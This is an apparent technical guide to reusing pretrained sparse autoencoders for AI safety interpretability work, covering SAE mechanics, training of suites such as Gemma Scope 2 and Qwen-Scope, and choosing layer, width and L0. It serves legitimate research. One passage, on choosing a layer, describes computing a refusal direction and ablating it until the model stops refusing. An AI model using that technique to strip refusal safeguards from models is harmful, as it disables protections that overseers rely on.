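# Reusing and validating pretrained sparse autoencoders in AI safety work

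## What sparse autoencoders are and why trained ones are reused

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. Researchers hope that each direction will match something a person can recognise, such as text in Chinese or a refusal to answer. Training a good SAE takes a lot of compute, so most people who use one in safety work download it from a released suite, a set of SAEs for one model family published together. Google DeepMind has published suites for its Gemma models, and Alibaba's Qwen team has published one for the Qwen models.

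### Activations, the residual stream and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (its embedding) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The intermediate numbers that the layers compute are the model's activations. Almost all current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector for each token called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines this vector as the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer has two sublayers, which read from the residual stream and add their results back into it. Attention moves information from one token's vector to another's, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in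 small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Researchers who study activations have to choose where to read them, such as the residual stream after layer 12 or the MLP output in layer 5. Such a location is called a site, or a hook point in interpretability software.

The individual numbers in a residual stream vector need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole space, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, without changing the model's behaviour, so the coordinate axes are not special. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions. The working hypothesis behind SAEs is that each concept corresponds to a direction, and that an activation is roughly a sum of the directions for the concepts present at that token, each multiplied by a strength. The superposition hypothesis adds that a network can represent more concepts than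 it has neurons. This is possible because the directions need not be at right angles to one another, as *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) explains. Overlapping directions interfere, but this is tolerable if only a few of them are active at once.

It is still unclear how much of a model fits this picture. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), the report on Google DeepMind's first suite, cites several lines of evidence that the picture holds for a significant fraction of activations, and also lists truly non-linear features among the open problems.

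### How an SAE encodes and decodes an activation

An SAE has two halves. The encoder maps an activation x, with n numbers, to a longer list f(x) of M numbers, most of them zero. The decoder maps that list back to an approximation of x:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Each of the M units is a latent, and M is the SAE's width. A latent has an encoder direction (its row of W_enc) and a decoder direction (its column of W_dec). The encoder direction is used to compute the latent's activation from x, which then scales the decoder direction before it is added to the reconstruction x̂. The decoder directions form the dictionary. Training adjusts the matrices W and the biases b so that x̂ is close to x while few latents are active.

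The activation function σ sets most entries to zero, and three versions are common. The oldest is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which sets only negative values to zero. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses the following case to show ReLU's weakness and motivate an alternative. Suppose the input to σ for one latent is 2.0 on tokens where its concept is present and 0.3 on tokens where it is absent. ReLU keeps the 0.3, which is a false positive. Lowering the latent's bias by 0.3 removes the false positive but also reduces the correct value from 2.0 to 1.7. The usual training penalty for ReLU SAEs, the L1 penalty, adds up the sizes of all latent values, so it also pushes correct values down.

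TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to GPT-4, keeps the k largest values at each token and sets the rest to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty, since k fixes the number of active latents in advance. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold θ:

JumpReLU_θ(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

With θ = 0.5, the latent in the example correctly outputs 0 and 2.0. The number of active latents can now vary from token to token, and the training penalty counts active latents directly. Thresholds are hard to train because a tiny change in θ doesn't affect the loss on almost any single activation, so the gradient is zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate the gradient of the expected loss, which changes smoothly with θ. On Gemma 2 9B, their JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as faithfully as TopK SAEs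 at the same sparsity, and often slightly better. Human raters found randomly chosen latents from both kinds of SAE about equally interpretable.

A two-dimensional example shows the parts at work. Take three latents with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and set all biases to zero. There are more directions than dimensions, so they overlap. The activation (3.2, 1.6) equals 2 times the first direction plus 2 times the third:

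2 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, 1.6)

An encoder cannot recover these values by reusing the decoder directions. The dot product of (3.2, 1.6) with the first latent's decoder direction, (1, 0), is 3.2, which is too high because 1.2 of it comes from the third latent. Using the encoder direction (1, −0.75) instead subtracts that 1.2 and gives 2. The third latent's encoder direction, (0, 1.25), also gives 2. The second latent's, (−4/3, 1), gives a negative number, which ReLU sets to zero.

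The same activation also equals 3.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second. Both descriptions are exact and use two latents, so counting active latents doesn't distinguish them. The L1 penalty is lower for the first description, whose values add up to 4 rather than 4.8. Even in two dimensions, an activation can have more than one exact, sparse description.

### Three scores: L0, FVU and delta loss

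People judge an SAE's sparsity and accuracy by three numbers. In the formulas, E stands for the average over many tokens.

L0 = E‖f(x)‖₀

This is the average number of latents active on a token. In the example it is 2.

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

FVU is the fraction of variance unexplained, in the form that *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) uses. The numerator is the average squared reconstruction error. The denominator is the variance, which is the average squared error of always predicting the mean activation x̄. A perfect SAE scores 0, and one that always outputs the mean scores 1. If the first latent in the example is 1.9 instead of 2, the reconstruction becomes (3.1, 1.6) and the squared error is 0.1² = 0.01. With a variance of 4 and the same error on every token, FVU is 0.01 / 4 = 0.0025, so the SAE explains 99.75% of the variance.

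delta loss = (prediction loss with x̂ in place of x) − (prediction loss with x)

To measure delta loss, a researcher runs the language model on text, replaces the activation at the SAE's site with the SAE's reconstruction, lets the remaining layers run on that, and records how much worse the model predicts the next token. Lieberum and colleagues call this measure "delta LM loss", Delisle and Tan call it "splice cost", and Gao and colleagues call it "delta cross-entropy".

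FVU measures the size of an SAE's reconstruction error, while delta loss measures how much that error affects the model's predictions, so SAEs with similar FVU can differ in delta loss. Across the Gemma Scope SAEs, Lieberum and colleagues found roughly comparable FVU at all sites but consistently higher delta loss for the residual stream. They conjecture that this is because every later layer depends on the residual stream, whereas a single sublayer contributes only a small part of it.

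A raw delta loss is also hard to judge in absolute terms, so Gao and colleagues translated theirs into training compute. With their 16-million-latent SAE spliced in, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on an older scale that uses the damage from setting the activation to zero as its baseline.

### Latents, features and two relatives of the SAE

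A latent is a unit in the SAE, and a feature is the concept that the latent is supposed to represent. Earlier papers used "feature" for both, so Lieberum and colleagues chose a separate word for the unit. The distinction is justified because the training objective favors small errors and few active latents, with no reference to concepts. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could meet both criteria perfectly by spreading its latents densely over the space of activations, but it would reveal no structure.

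A latent's label can also be inaccurate. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an earlier automated scoring method gave high marks to an explanation that covered every instance of "stop". A latent labelled "deception" in a public browser may likewise respond to something narrower or broader than deception. One concept can also correspond to several latents, because a latent from a narrower SAE often seems to split into several specialised ones in wider SAEs.

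Released suites often include relatives of the SAE, such as transcoders. A transcoder uses sparse latents to predict an MLP sublayer's output from its input. It therefore models the sublayer's computation, rather than the activations at a single point, as an SAE does. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders on every layer of the Gemma 3 models for *Gemma Scope 2*, to help researchers trace how latents in earlier layers produce latents in later ones.

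A crosscoder learns one shared set of latents from the activations of several layers or models. It is meant to capture concepts that persist across layers, but *fmxcoders* reports that in standard crosscoders only one or two layers on average effectively drive each latent.

### Why people reuse trained SAEs

The first reason researchers reuse trained SAEs is that training them can take a lot of compute and storage. The original Gemma Scope, from 2024, is still the best-documented case. Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. The main release held over 400 SAEs with more than 30 million latents in total, and each SAE was trained on between 4 and 16 billion tokens. The team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. The activations for 8 billion tokens at one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B took up about 100 tebibytes.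 Rerunning the language model for every SAE would have cost even more. The team calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once.

Training also goes wrong in ways that take experience to prevent. Some latents "die", meaning they stop activating partway through training and never recover. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died in runs without countermeasures, compared with 7% in their largest SAE, which used countermeasures.

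Training a full suite of SAEs remains expensive in newer work. McDougall and colleagues still call a comprehensive, high-quality suite costly compared with linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on activations with labelled examples. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which presents SAEs for Qwen3 models, describes a full suite for large models as highly resource-intensive. Most academic groups cannot train wide SAEs on every layer of a large model. The argument for reuse is weaker for a single small SAE, because a researcher who needs one narrow SAE on one layer can train it. Delisle and Tan trained theirs for 20,000 steps of 4,096 activations, or about 82 million activation vectors, roughly a fiftieth of what the least-trained Gemma Scope SAEs received.

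The second reason is that it is useful to study the same dictionary as other people. Interpretability researchers use GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, as a standard test subject. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) calls Joseph Bloom's set of SAEs for this model the de facto reference release. The set covers all twelve residual stream positions with 24,576 latents each, and every latent has an automatically generated label on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents. When a paper cites one of these latents by number, readers can look it up and try it on their own text. A privately trained SAE has its own numbering and at first no labels, and other groups cannot check claims about it until its owner publishes the weights.

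### What safety researchers want from them, and the central difficulty

Four uses recur in safety work. The first is detection, where active latents flag possible problems in a model's input or output. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) built a multilingual classifier for toxic text this way.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations, most simply by adding a multiple α of a latent's decoder direction d to the residual stream vector h:

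h′ = h + αd

A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative one suppresses it. In one case from *Qwen-Scope*, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the latents by activation strength on the faulty answer and found a highly active latent for Chinese text, number 6159. When they suppressed it, the answer stayed in English.

In auditing, researchers search a model's latents for signs of something its outputs do not show. McDougall and colleagues hope SAEs could help verify whether a model is reasoning faithfully, planning deceptively or pursuing hidden goals. They pose this as an open problem, along with how SAEs compare with simple baselines on such tasks.

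The fourth use is comparing two versions of a model, such as before and after fine-tuning, to find what the extra training changed. Crosscoders trained on both versions can separate the latents they share from those exclusive to one. An auditor would most like to interpret the exclusive latents, but Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that these tend to be active on many tokens and to mix several meanings.

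All four uses face the same difficulty when the SAE comes from someone else, because an SAE describes one model, at one site, on one distribution of text. The site matters even within a single model. In an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues found that most feature directions drift substantially from layer to layer, including layers where the feature stays strong. The text matters too. When Lieberum and colleagues tested their SAEs on different kinds of data, delta loss was lowest on formulaic mathematics problems and highest on Europarl, a multilingual dataset. They attributed the Europarl result to the mostly English text in training.

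*SharedSAE* (2026) reports that SAEs trained separately on different language models have latents that only partly match. Yet researchers often want to study a model for which no SAE exists. An SAE's source model is the exact model whose activations it was trained on, and its target model is the one on which someone now uses it. In *SteerRM* (2026), the source is the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's open model, and the targets are reward models, which score answers when other models are trained. Before using the SAEs to correct biases in those scores, *SteerRM* compared SAEs from two sites to see which better preserved the reward model's behaviour when the reconstruction replaced the real activation.

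## How released suites are trained, and how to choose among them

The people who train a suite choose each SAE's model, site, training text, width and L0, and everyone else picks from the combinations they publish. This section uses Gemma Scope 2, the suite for Google's Gemma 3 models, as its example. McDougall and colleagues kept most of the first Gemma Scope's method and mainly describe what they changed, so several steps below come from Lieberum and colleagues' paper on the first suite.

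### How Google DeepMind trained Gemma Scope 2

**Text and site.** The team ran each Gemma 3 base model on text from the same distribution as its pretraining data and recorded activations at three sites in every layer:

- the outputs of all attention heads, joined into one vector, before the attention sublayer's final linear map
- the MLP output, after normalisation
- the residual stream, after the MLP has added its result

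They trained a separate SAE for each site and layer.

Lieberum and colleagues left padding and the tokens that mark the start and end of a text out of training. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), a suite for Llama 3.1 8B, also drops the start and end markers. The Qwen team removed activations with extremely large norms, which in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B occur mostly at the first token of a sequence. SAEs from these suites have therefore had little or no training on the first position, and users should ignore what the latents do there.

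Activations from the same document resemble one another, so a batch of neighbouring tokens would be repetitive. Lieberum and colleagues therefore shuffled activations in buckets of about a million. They suspected that a perfect shuffle would help little, but did not test this. During training they also divided the activations by a constant for each site, so that the same settings would work at every site. They then built that constant into the SAE's weights after training.

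**Initialisation.** Each decoder direction starts as a random vector of length 1. The encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, so each latent initially detects the same direction it writes. Training then adjusts the encoder and decoder separately. All biases start at zero and all JumpReLU thresholds at 0.001.

**The loss.** The first Gemma Scope added a penalty of λ‖f(x)‖₀ to the squared reconstruction error, so every active latent cost the same amount λ. The trainers could not set L0 directly. They had to try several values of λ and see what L0 came out. Gemma Scope 2 uses a quadratic penalty around a target L*:

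loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (2 / L*) (‖f(x)‖₀ − L*)²

With a target of 50, the penalty is zero when 50 latents are active, 25λ when 25 are active and 100λ when 100 are, so the loss now discourages having too few active latents as well as too many. McDougall and colleagues chose the factor 2/L* so that, at twice the target, the new penalty would push towards sparsity roughly as strongly as the old one. By the formula, the two penalties are equal in size at that point, but the new one is four times as steep, which matters when reusing a value of λ from the older loss.

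**The penalty on frequent latents.** An SAE can meet its L0 target and still contain a few latents that are active almost everywhere. The first Gemma Scope had a cluster of them. The new suite adds a second penalty, which targets latents that are active on a large share of tokens. McDougall and colleagues report that this eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. They also found that frequent latents score slightly lower on automated tests of interpretability. But with this penalty, a concept present on more than 10% of the training tokens, such as "this text is in English", cannot have a single latent that is active wherever the concept applies.

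**Nested widths.** The Gemma Scope 2 team also used Matryoshka training. *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, Decode Research's guide for the SAELens library, describes a loss that adds the reconstruction error of the full SAE to that of smaller SAEs made from its first latents, for example the first 4,096 and the first 8,192 of 16,384. The early latents have to reconstruct activations without the later ones, so they tend to fire often and represent general features. In Gemma Scope 2, low-numbered latents do fire more often than high-numbered ones, although the order is not strict.

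The remaining settings were the same for every run:

| Setting | Value in Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|
| Optimiser | Adam, β₁ = 0, β₂ = 0.999, ε = 10⁻⁸ |
| Learning rate | 7 × 10⁻⁵, reached from a tenth of that over the first 1,000 steps |
| Batch size | 4,096 activations |
| Sparsity coefficient | rises from 0 to λ over the first 50,000 steps (10,000 in the first Gemma Scope) |
| JumpReLU bandwidth | 0.001 |
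| Decoder directions | rescaled to length 1 after every step |

The bandwidth sets how close a latent's input must be to its threshold to affect the threshold's estimated gradient. Lieberum and colleagues found that a large bandwidth produced sparse SAEs with worse reconstruction, and that the thresholds failed to train at all with a very small one.

Lieberum and colleagues trained each SAE for a fixed number of tokens that depended on its width: 4 billion for SAEs with about 16,000 latents, 16 billion for those with about a million, and 8 billion for the rest. At 4,096 activations per step, 8 billion tokens is about 2 million steps. One step for an SAE with 131,000 latents took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, so all 2 million would take about a day once the activations were on disk. McDougall and colleagues do not give training lengths for Gemma Scope 2. It is reasonable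 to guess that they kept the earlier lengths, since their report concentrates on changes. Decode Research advises at least 2 billion tokens for the original JumpReLU loss. After the main training, McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few SAEs end to end, using the language model's predictions as well as reconstruction error.

### How the instruction-tuned SAEs differ

Every SAE in Gemma Scope 2 comes in two versions, one for the base model and one for the instruction-tuned model. To make the second version, McDougall and colleagues copied the weights of the corresponding base-model SAE and continued training on conversations. The user prompts came from two public datasets, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the matching Gemma model generated the responses.

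The first Gemma Scope's only SAEs for instruction-tuned models covered three layers of Gemma 2 9B. Lieberum and colleagues trained them on ordinary pretraining documents wrapped in chat formatting, so the training data included none of the model's own answers. This matters for work on refusal, since a model's refusals occur in its own answers.

McDougall and colleagues report that starting from the base-model SAE makes training converge faster and sparsity more stable, and lets users compare the two versions directly. For example, latent 500 in the instruction-tuned SAE began as latent 500 in the base-model SAE. It may have changed during fine-tuning, so a label written for one version needs checking before it is applied to the other.

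### Four suites compared

A safety researcher working with open models is likely to consider four suites: Llama Scope, Gemma Scope 2, Qwen-Scope, and a suite for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. Llama Scope is the oldest, from October 2024. *Qwen-Scope* appeared in May 2026. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, from another group at Alibaba, described the Qwen3 suite in June. The entries below follow each suite's own report because comparison tables elsewhere contain errors. For example, the table in the June paper lists a 128K width that Gemma Scope 2 does not have and omits its 1M width.

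| | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope | Qwen3-Instruct suite | Llama Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B, 30B-A3B; Qwen3.5 2B, 9B, 27B, 35B-A3B | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B, 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Base or instruct | Both | Base, except Qwen3.5-27B (instruct) | Instruct | Base |
| Sites | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output; also transcoders and crosscoders | Residual stream | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output; residual stream only for 8B | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output; also transcoders |
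| Layers | All | All | All for 1.7B and 4B; 0–8 for 8B | All |
| SAE widths | 16K and 256K at all layers; 64K too at four layers, and 1M there for the residual stream | 32K (1.7B, 2B), 64K (8B, 9B), 80K (27B), 32K and 128K (30B, 35B) | 16K and 65K (1.7B), 16K (4B), 65K (8B) | 32K, 128K |
| L0 | 10 and 100 at all layers; 10, 50 and 150 at four layers | 50, 100 | 80 and 160 (1.7B), 80 (4B), 160 (8B) | About 50 |
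| Activation function | JumpReLU | TopK | JumpReLU | TopK in training, JumpReLU in use |
| Training text | Gemma 3 pretraining distribution; chats for the instruct version | Qwen pretraining data | FineWeb-Edu, educational web pages | SlimPajama, a mix of web text, code, papers and books |
| Is the text public? | No, apart from the chat prompts | No | Yes | Yes |

Qwen-Scope covers the most recent models of the four suites, but only at the residual stream, and only Qwen3.5-27B has SAEs trained on the instruct version. The suite's two largest models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their weights on each token. For these two models, the narrow SAEs all have an L0 of 50 and the wide ones an L0 of 100, so a user who compares narrow and wide SAEs cannot tell whether a difference comes from width or sparsity.

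The Qwen3-Instruct suite matches the models people deploy, but it was trained on ordinary web pages rather than conversations. When the June paper appeared, the weights had not been released and were due "in the coming months", so anyone planning to use them will need to check that they are available.

The activation function matters most for detection. With TopK, a latent can be zero because 50 others are stronger at that token. He et al. replaced TopK after training with a threshold, chosen so that about 50 latents are active on average. Whether a latent is active then depends only on its own input. Decode Research now classes plain TopK as a legacy design and recommends JumpReLU or BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch instead of the number at each token. Qwen-Scope's use of TopK is no reason to reject it, since human raters found TopK and JumpReLU latents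 about equally interpretable. But a safety monitor built on one of its latents should be tested on inputs where many other concepts are present.

### Choosing the source model and the site

The safest choice is a suite trained on the exact model under study, including the same version (base or instruct). SAEs trained on a base model often work on its instruct version too, but the user has to test whether they do. If two suites fit equally well, the one with public training text has an advantage, because the user can run the SAE on the same kind of text and train a comparable SAE if needed.

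Some models have no released suite. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a hackathon project on how models refuse dangerous biology questions, used the first Gemma Scope for its main results on Gemma 2. The team trained its own SAE for Gemma 4 because Google had not released a suite for that model at the time. Homemade SAEs can be very small. One of the project's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B had 6,144 latents and was trained for 5,000 steps on a graphics card with 4 GB of memory. Its training text included about 222 hazard-related samples. An SAE like that can help with one narrow question, but it was trained on far too little text to serve as a general dictionary of the model's concepts.

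The residual stream is the natural default site for detection and steering, since every earlier layer has written to it. It is also the only site that all four suites cover for every model. Attention and MLP SAEs are more useful for finding which part of a layer adds a concept to the residual stream. Transcoders are meant for tracing computations from layer to layer.

The ranking of sites by reconstruction quality varies between models. Residual stream SAEs had higher delta loss than SAEs at other sites in both Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, He and colleagues found that residual stream SAEs generally did best on all their measures. In Qwen3-1.7B, SAEs on attention outputs did worst at preserving the model's predictions. Users therefore have to compare sites on the model they are studying.

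Different suites can also use the same site name for different vectors. In Gemma Scope 2, "attention output" means the vector before the sublayer's final linear map, while in the Qwen3-Instruct suite it means the vector after that map. An SAE trained on one cannot be used on the other.

### Choosing a layer

A suite with an SAE at every layer doesn't say which layer to use. The June paper on the Qwen3-Instruct suite chose one for refusal without using SAEs at all, by a method that Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. For every layer, and for each token position after the user's instruction, the team took the mean residual stream activation on harmful prompts and subtracted the mean on harmless ones. The result is a candidate "refusal direction" r for each layer and position. They then tested each candidate:

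1. They removed r from the activations on harmful prompts and measured how often the model still refused. The lowest refusal rate wins.
2. They added r on harmless prompts. The model had to start refusing at least some of them.
3. They removed r on harmless prompts and measured the change in the model's output probabilities, as a KL divergence. It had to stay below 0.1, which rules out directions that disrupt the model in general.
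4. They considered only the first 80% of layers, because a direction near the end may simply suppress the words of a refusal.

This led them to layer 18 of 28 in Qwen3-1.7B and to layer 19 in Qwen3-4B. They then ran the SAE at that layer on one example of a refusal, kept the latents that were active on at least five tokens, and tried steering with each one. Choosing the layer first is sensible because the choice is based on an effect on behaviour and does not depend on how good any particular SAE is. The released SAEs for Qwen3-8B stop at layer 8 of 36, so they would miss refusal if it arises at a similar depth in that model.

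Once the task has narrowed the options, you can use reconstruction quality to pick between neighbouring layers. In Qwen3-1.7B, residual stream and MLP SAEs preserved the model's predictions well in the first two layers, much less well in layers 2 to 4, and better again in later layers.

Layer numbering also varies. Gemma Scope 2 and the Qwen3-Instruct suite count from 0, while the *Qwen-Scope* report lists layers from 1. An SAE loaded one layer off will still run without an error.

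### Width and feature splitting

At the same L0, a wider SAE reconstructs activations better. The main argument against choosing the widest one available is feature splitting, in which one broad latent in a narrow SAE becomes several narrow latents in a wide one. For example, a narrow SAE might have one latent for refusal, while a wide SAE might have separate latents for refusing weapons questions, refusing medical advice and refusing to write malware.

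The sparsity objective rewards splitting latents this way. A narrow SAE uses two latents, "refusal" and "weapons", to represent a refusal to answer a question about weapons. A wide SAE has room for one latent that means both, so it can reconstruct the activation just as well with fewer active latents. Lieberum and colleagues think it plausible that wide SAEs use part of their extra capacity for frequent combinations like this instead of new concepts. To help others study the question, they released a series of SAEs for the same site, with widths from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents.

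He and colleagues give an example that could show either new features or feature splitting. They started from a latent in Llama Scope that responds to historical events harmful to humanity, and collected the latents with the most similar decoder directions: 12 from narrow SAEs and 24 from one four times as wide. All 36 related to events such as wars, pandemics and disasters. The wide SAE had a latent that responds only to Brexit, whereas the closest match in the narrow SAEs was a general one for historical movements. They conclude that wide SAEs learn new features. But splitting can also replace a general latent with a more specific one, and one example doesn't show how often each happens.

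Because of splitting, a detector built on one narrow refusal latent will miss other kinds of refusal. In feature absorption, a related problem, a specific latent takes over from a general one on some inputs, so the general latent does not activate on cases it seems to cover. In the June Qwen3 paper, attention-output SAEs with 65K latents preserved the model's predictions less reliably than those with 16K, and the paper suggests splitting and absorption as possible causes. Matryoshka training is meant to protect the general latents, and Decode Research says it helps avoid absorption, but McDougall and colleagues list whether it resolves splitting as an open question.

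A narrow SAE, by contrast, may lack the concept altogether. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used a Qwen-Scope SAE with 32,768 latents to study refusals and wrong answers. It found that one of the latents that make up the refusal direction, number 2191, promotes the word "As", a common opening for refusals ("As an AI..."). A search of all the latents in that SAE found no equivalent marker for wrong answers, but a wider SAE, or one with a different L0, might contain one.

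Wide SAEs are also large. A Llama Scope SAE with 131,072 latents and 4,096 input dimensions has about 1.07 billion parameters in its encoder and decoder, more than an eighth as many as the model it was trained on. A medium-width SAE is a reasonable starting point, and a wider one from the same site can help check for feature splitting.

### Choosing L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE trained far from it learns the wrong directions. For years, researchers had treated the choice of L0 as a preference between shorter descriptions (lower L0) and better reconstruction (higher L0).

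For example, suppose a model has two concepts, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Half the tokens contain both concepts, the other half contain one, and an SAE can use only one latent per token. If its two latents have the right directions, the squared error is 0 on tokens with one concept and 1 on tokens with both, for an average of 0.5. If each latent's direction is tilted 30 degrees towards the other, the error rises to 0.25 on tokens with one concept but falls to 0.13 on tokens with both, for an average of 0.19. The wrong directions give a lower average error, so training will move towards them.

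Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial data, where they knew the true directions. Their first experiment used five concepts, with two present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five directions. Another SAE, started at the correct solution but trained with an L0 of 1.8, moved away from it. One concept tended to occur together with each of the others, and their latents came to include some of its direction. When they made the correlation negative, the latents included that direction with a minus sign.

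A larger experiment had 50 concepts and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for an SAE with the true directions, so choosing between them on reconstruction would favor the wrong one. Setting the L0 too high did less harm than setting it too low. An SAE with an L0 of 18 still had many correct latents, whereas at an L0 of 5 every latent was affected.

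The true directions in a real language model are unknown, so the evidence there is indirect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 latents at many values of L0 on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and tested how well small groups of latents could solve more than 100 classification tasks. Performance peaked near an L0 of 200 in both models. The average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions, which should rise when latents mix several concepts, rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200.

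Most released SAEs are well below that. All the suites in the table have an L0 of 160 or less, and many of their SAEs are at 50 or under. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this helps explain disappointing steering results, since adding a mixed latent pushes the model towards several concepts at once and away from others.

The figure of 200 may not apply to other models. It comes from two small models and one SAE width, and the right value probably depends on the model, the layer and the training text. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that their similarity measure is better at ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low than at finding the best one. In one of their Gemma tests, the measure barely changed over a wide range of L0 values.

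Their results do suggest erring toward a higher L0, particularly with JumpReLU SAEs, which kept more of their classification performance at high L0 than BatchTopK SAEs did. McDougall and colleagues also found that raising L0 within the range of Gemma Scope 2 had no significant effect on how interpretable the latents were. But a higher L0 gives an analyst more to read, with 150 active latents per token instead of 50.

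### A worked choice: refusal in Gemma 3 4B IT

Suppose a team wants to find out what happens inside Gemma 3 4B IT, a 4-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, when it refuses a request. They also want to detect and steer refusals.

**Source model.** Gemma Scope 2 includes a set of SAEs for this exact model, and these SAEs were fine-tuned on the model's own responses. The team should use that set rather than the one for the base model.

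**Site.** They want to detect and steer, so they choose the residual stream. In the published files this is the folder `resid_post`.

**Layer.** That folder covers layers 9, 17, 22 and 29, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth. The team first computes refusal directions at all layers, as the Qwen3 study did, and finds where removing the direction stops the model from refusing. Layer 29 is outside the 80% limit, and based on the Qwen3 results, layers 17 and 22 are the most likely candidates. If the best layer is far from all four, a second folder, `resid_post_all`, has SAEs for every layer, but only with widths of 16K or 256K and an L0 of 10 or 100.

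**Width.** McDougall and colleagues recommend 64K or 256K latents in the model card for this set. The team starts with the 64K SAE and looks for latents that are active on many kinds of refusal. They then run the same prompts through the 256K SAE at the same layer. If several latents there divide the refusals by topic, a detector will need all of them.

The card recommends the "medium" L0 setting, 30 to 60, for most tasks. Research on wrong L0 suggests using a higher value, so the team also loads the "large" SAE, which has an L0 of 60 to 150. A refusal latent that appears only in the medium SAE may be a mixture of correlated concepts, and the team should not build on it without further tests. Each SAE's exact L0 is in its `config.json` file.

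For layer 17, the SAELens release name would be `gemma-scope-2-4b-it-resid_post` and the SAE name, following the card's pattern, would be `layer_17_width_64k_l0_medium`. The card's sample code uses layer 12, which is not among the four layers in that folder, so copying it unchanged is likely to fail.

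## Checking where an SAE came from

An SAE file contains little besides numbers. Each file described on the *Qwen-Scope* model card, for example, holds four arrays: the encoder and decoder matrices and their biases. The arrays do not identify the source model, layer or training text. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B all have a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, so an SAE trained on one of them will run on the other three without an error. Users therefore need a written record of where the SAE came from, and they have to check it for mistakes, which occur even in the documentation of well-known suites.

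### Source model, site and layer

The record should identify the exact model weights the SAE was trained on. *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (Kroonen AI, 2026) describes an SAE trained on the "base model", but its sample code and training details both list the repository `Qwen/Qwen3.5-9B`. Qwen says that repository holds the post-trained model and that the pretrained one is in `Qwen3.5-9B-Base`. Kroonen AI also trained an SAE on its own fine-tuned version, so "base" may only mean "before our fine-tuning". Someone who takes "base" to mean pretrained could find a refusal latent in this SAE and conclude that refusal arose in pretraining, when post-training may have produced it.

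On many model cards, "base model" means the model that something was built from. *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders* (dams2005), for example, lists Olmo-3-7B-Think as the "base model", although it is a reasoning model. Cards can also contain errors. On the card for the Gemma 3 4B IT suite, McDougall and colleagues write that the `resid_post` SAEs come from the 270M pretrained model. The repository's name and the rest of the card contradict this, so the sentence is probably left over from another card. Checking the encoder's input size can rule out a model of a different size, but it cannot distinguish a pretrained model from its instruction-tuned version.

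The record should include the source model's revision (the ID of one saved version of its repository) as well as its name, because the publisher may later change the weights or tokenizer under the same name. Without the revision, a user may blame the SAE for poor reconstruction caused by a change in the model.

A layer number is ambiguous unless it is clear whether counting starts at 0 or 1. The *Qwen-Scope* report counts from 1, but the model card for its Qwen3.5-9B SAEs counts from 0. Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b*, the software documentation for a larger model in the suite, matches `layer0` to the output of the first transformer layer, so the file names count from 0. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the list of hidden states starts with the embeddings, so the output of layer 15 is entry 16, as dams2005 points out. A user whose layer number is off by one may wrongly conclude that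 the SAE is bad, or that a concept appears one layer earlier or later than it does.

### Training text and the Pile mistake

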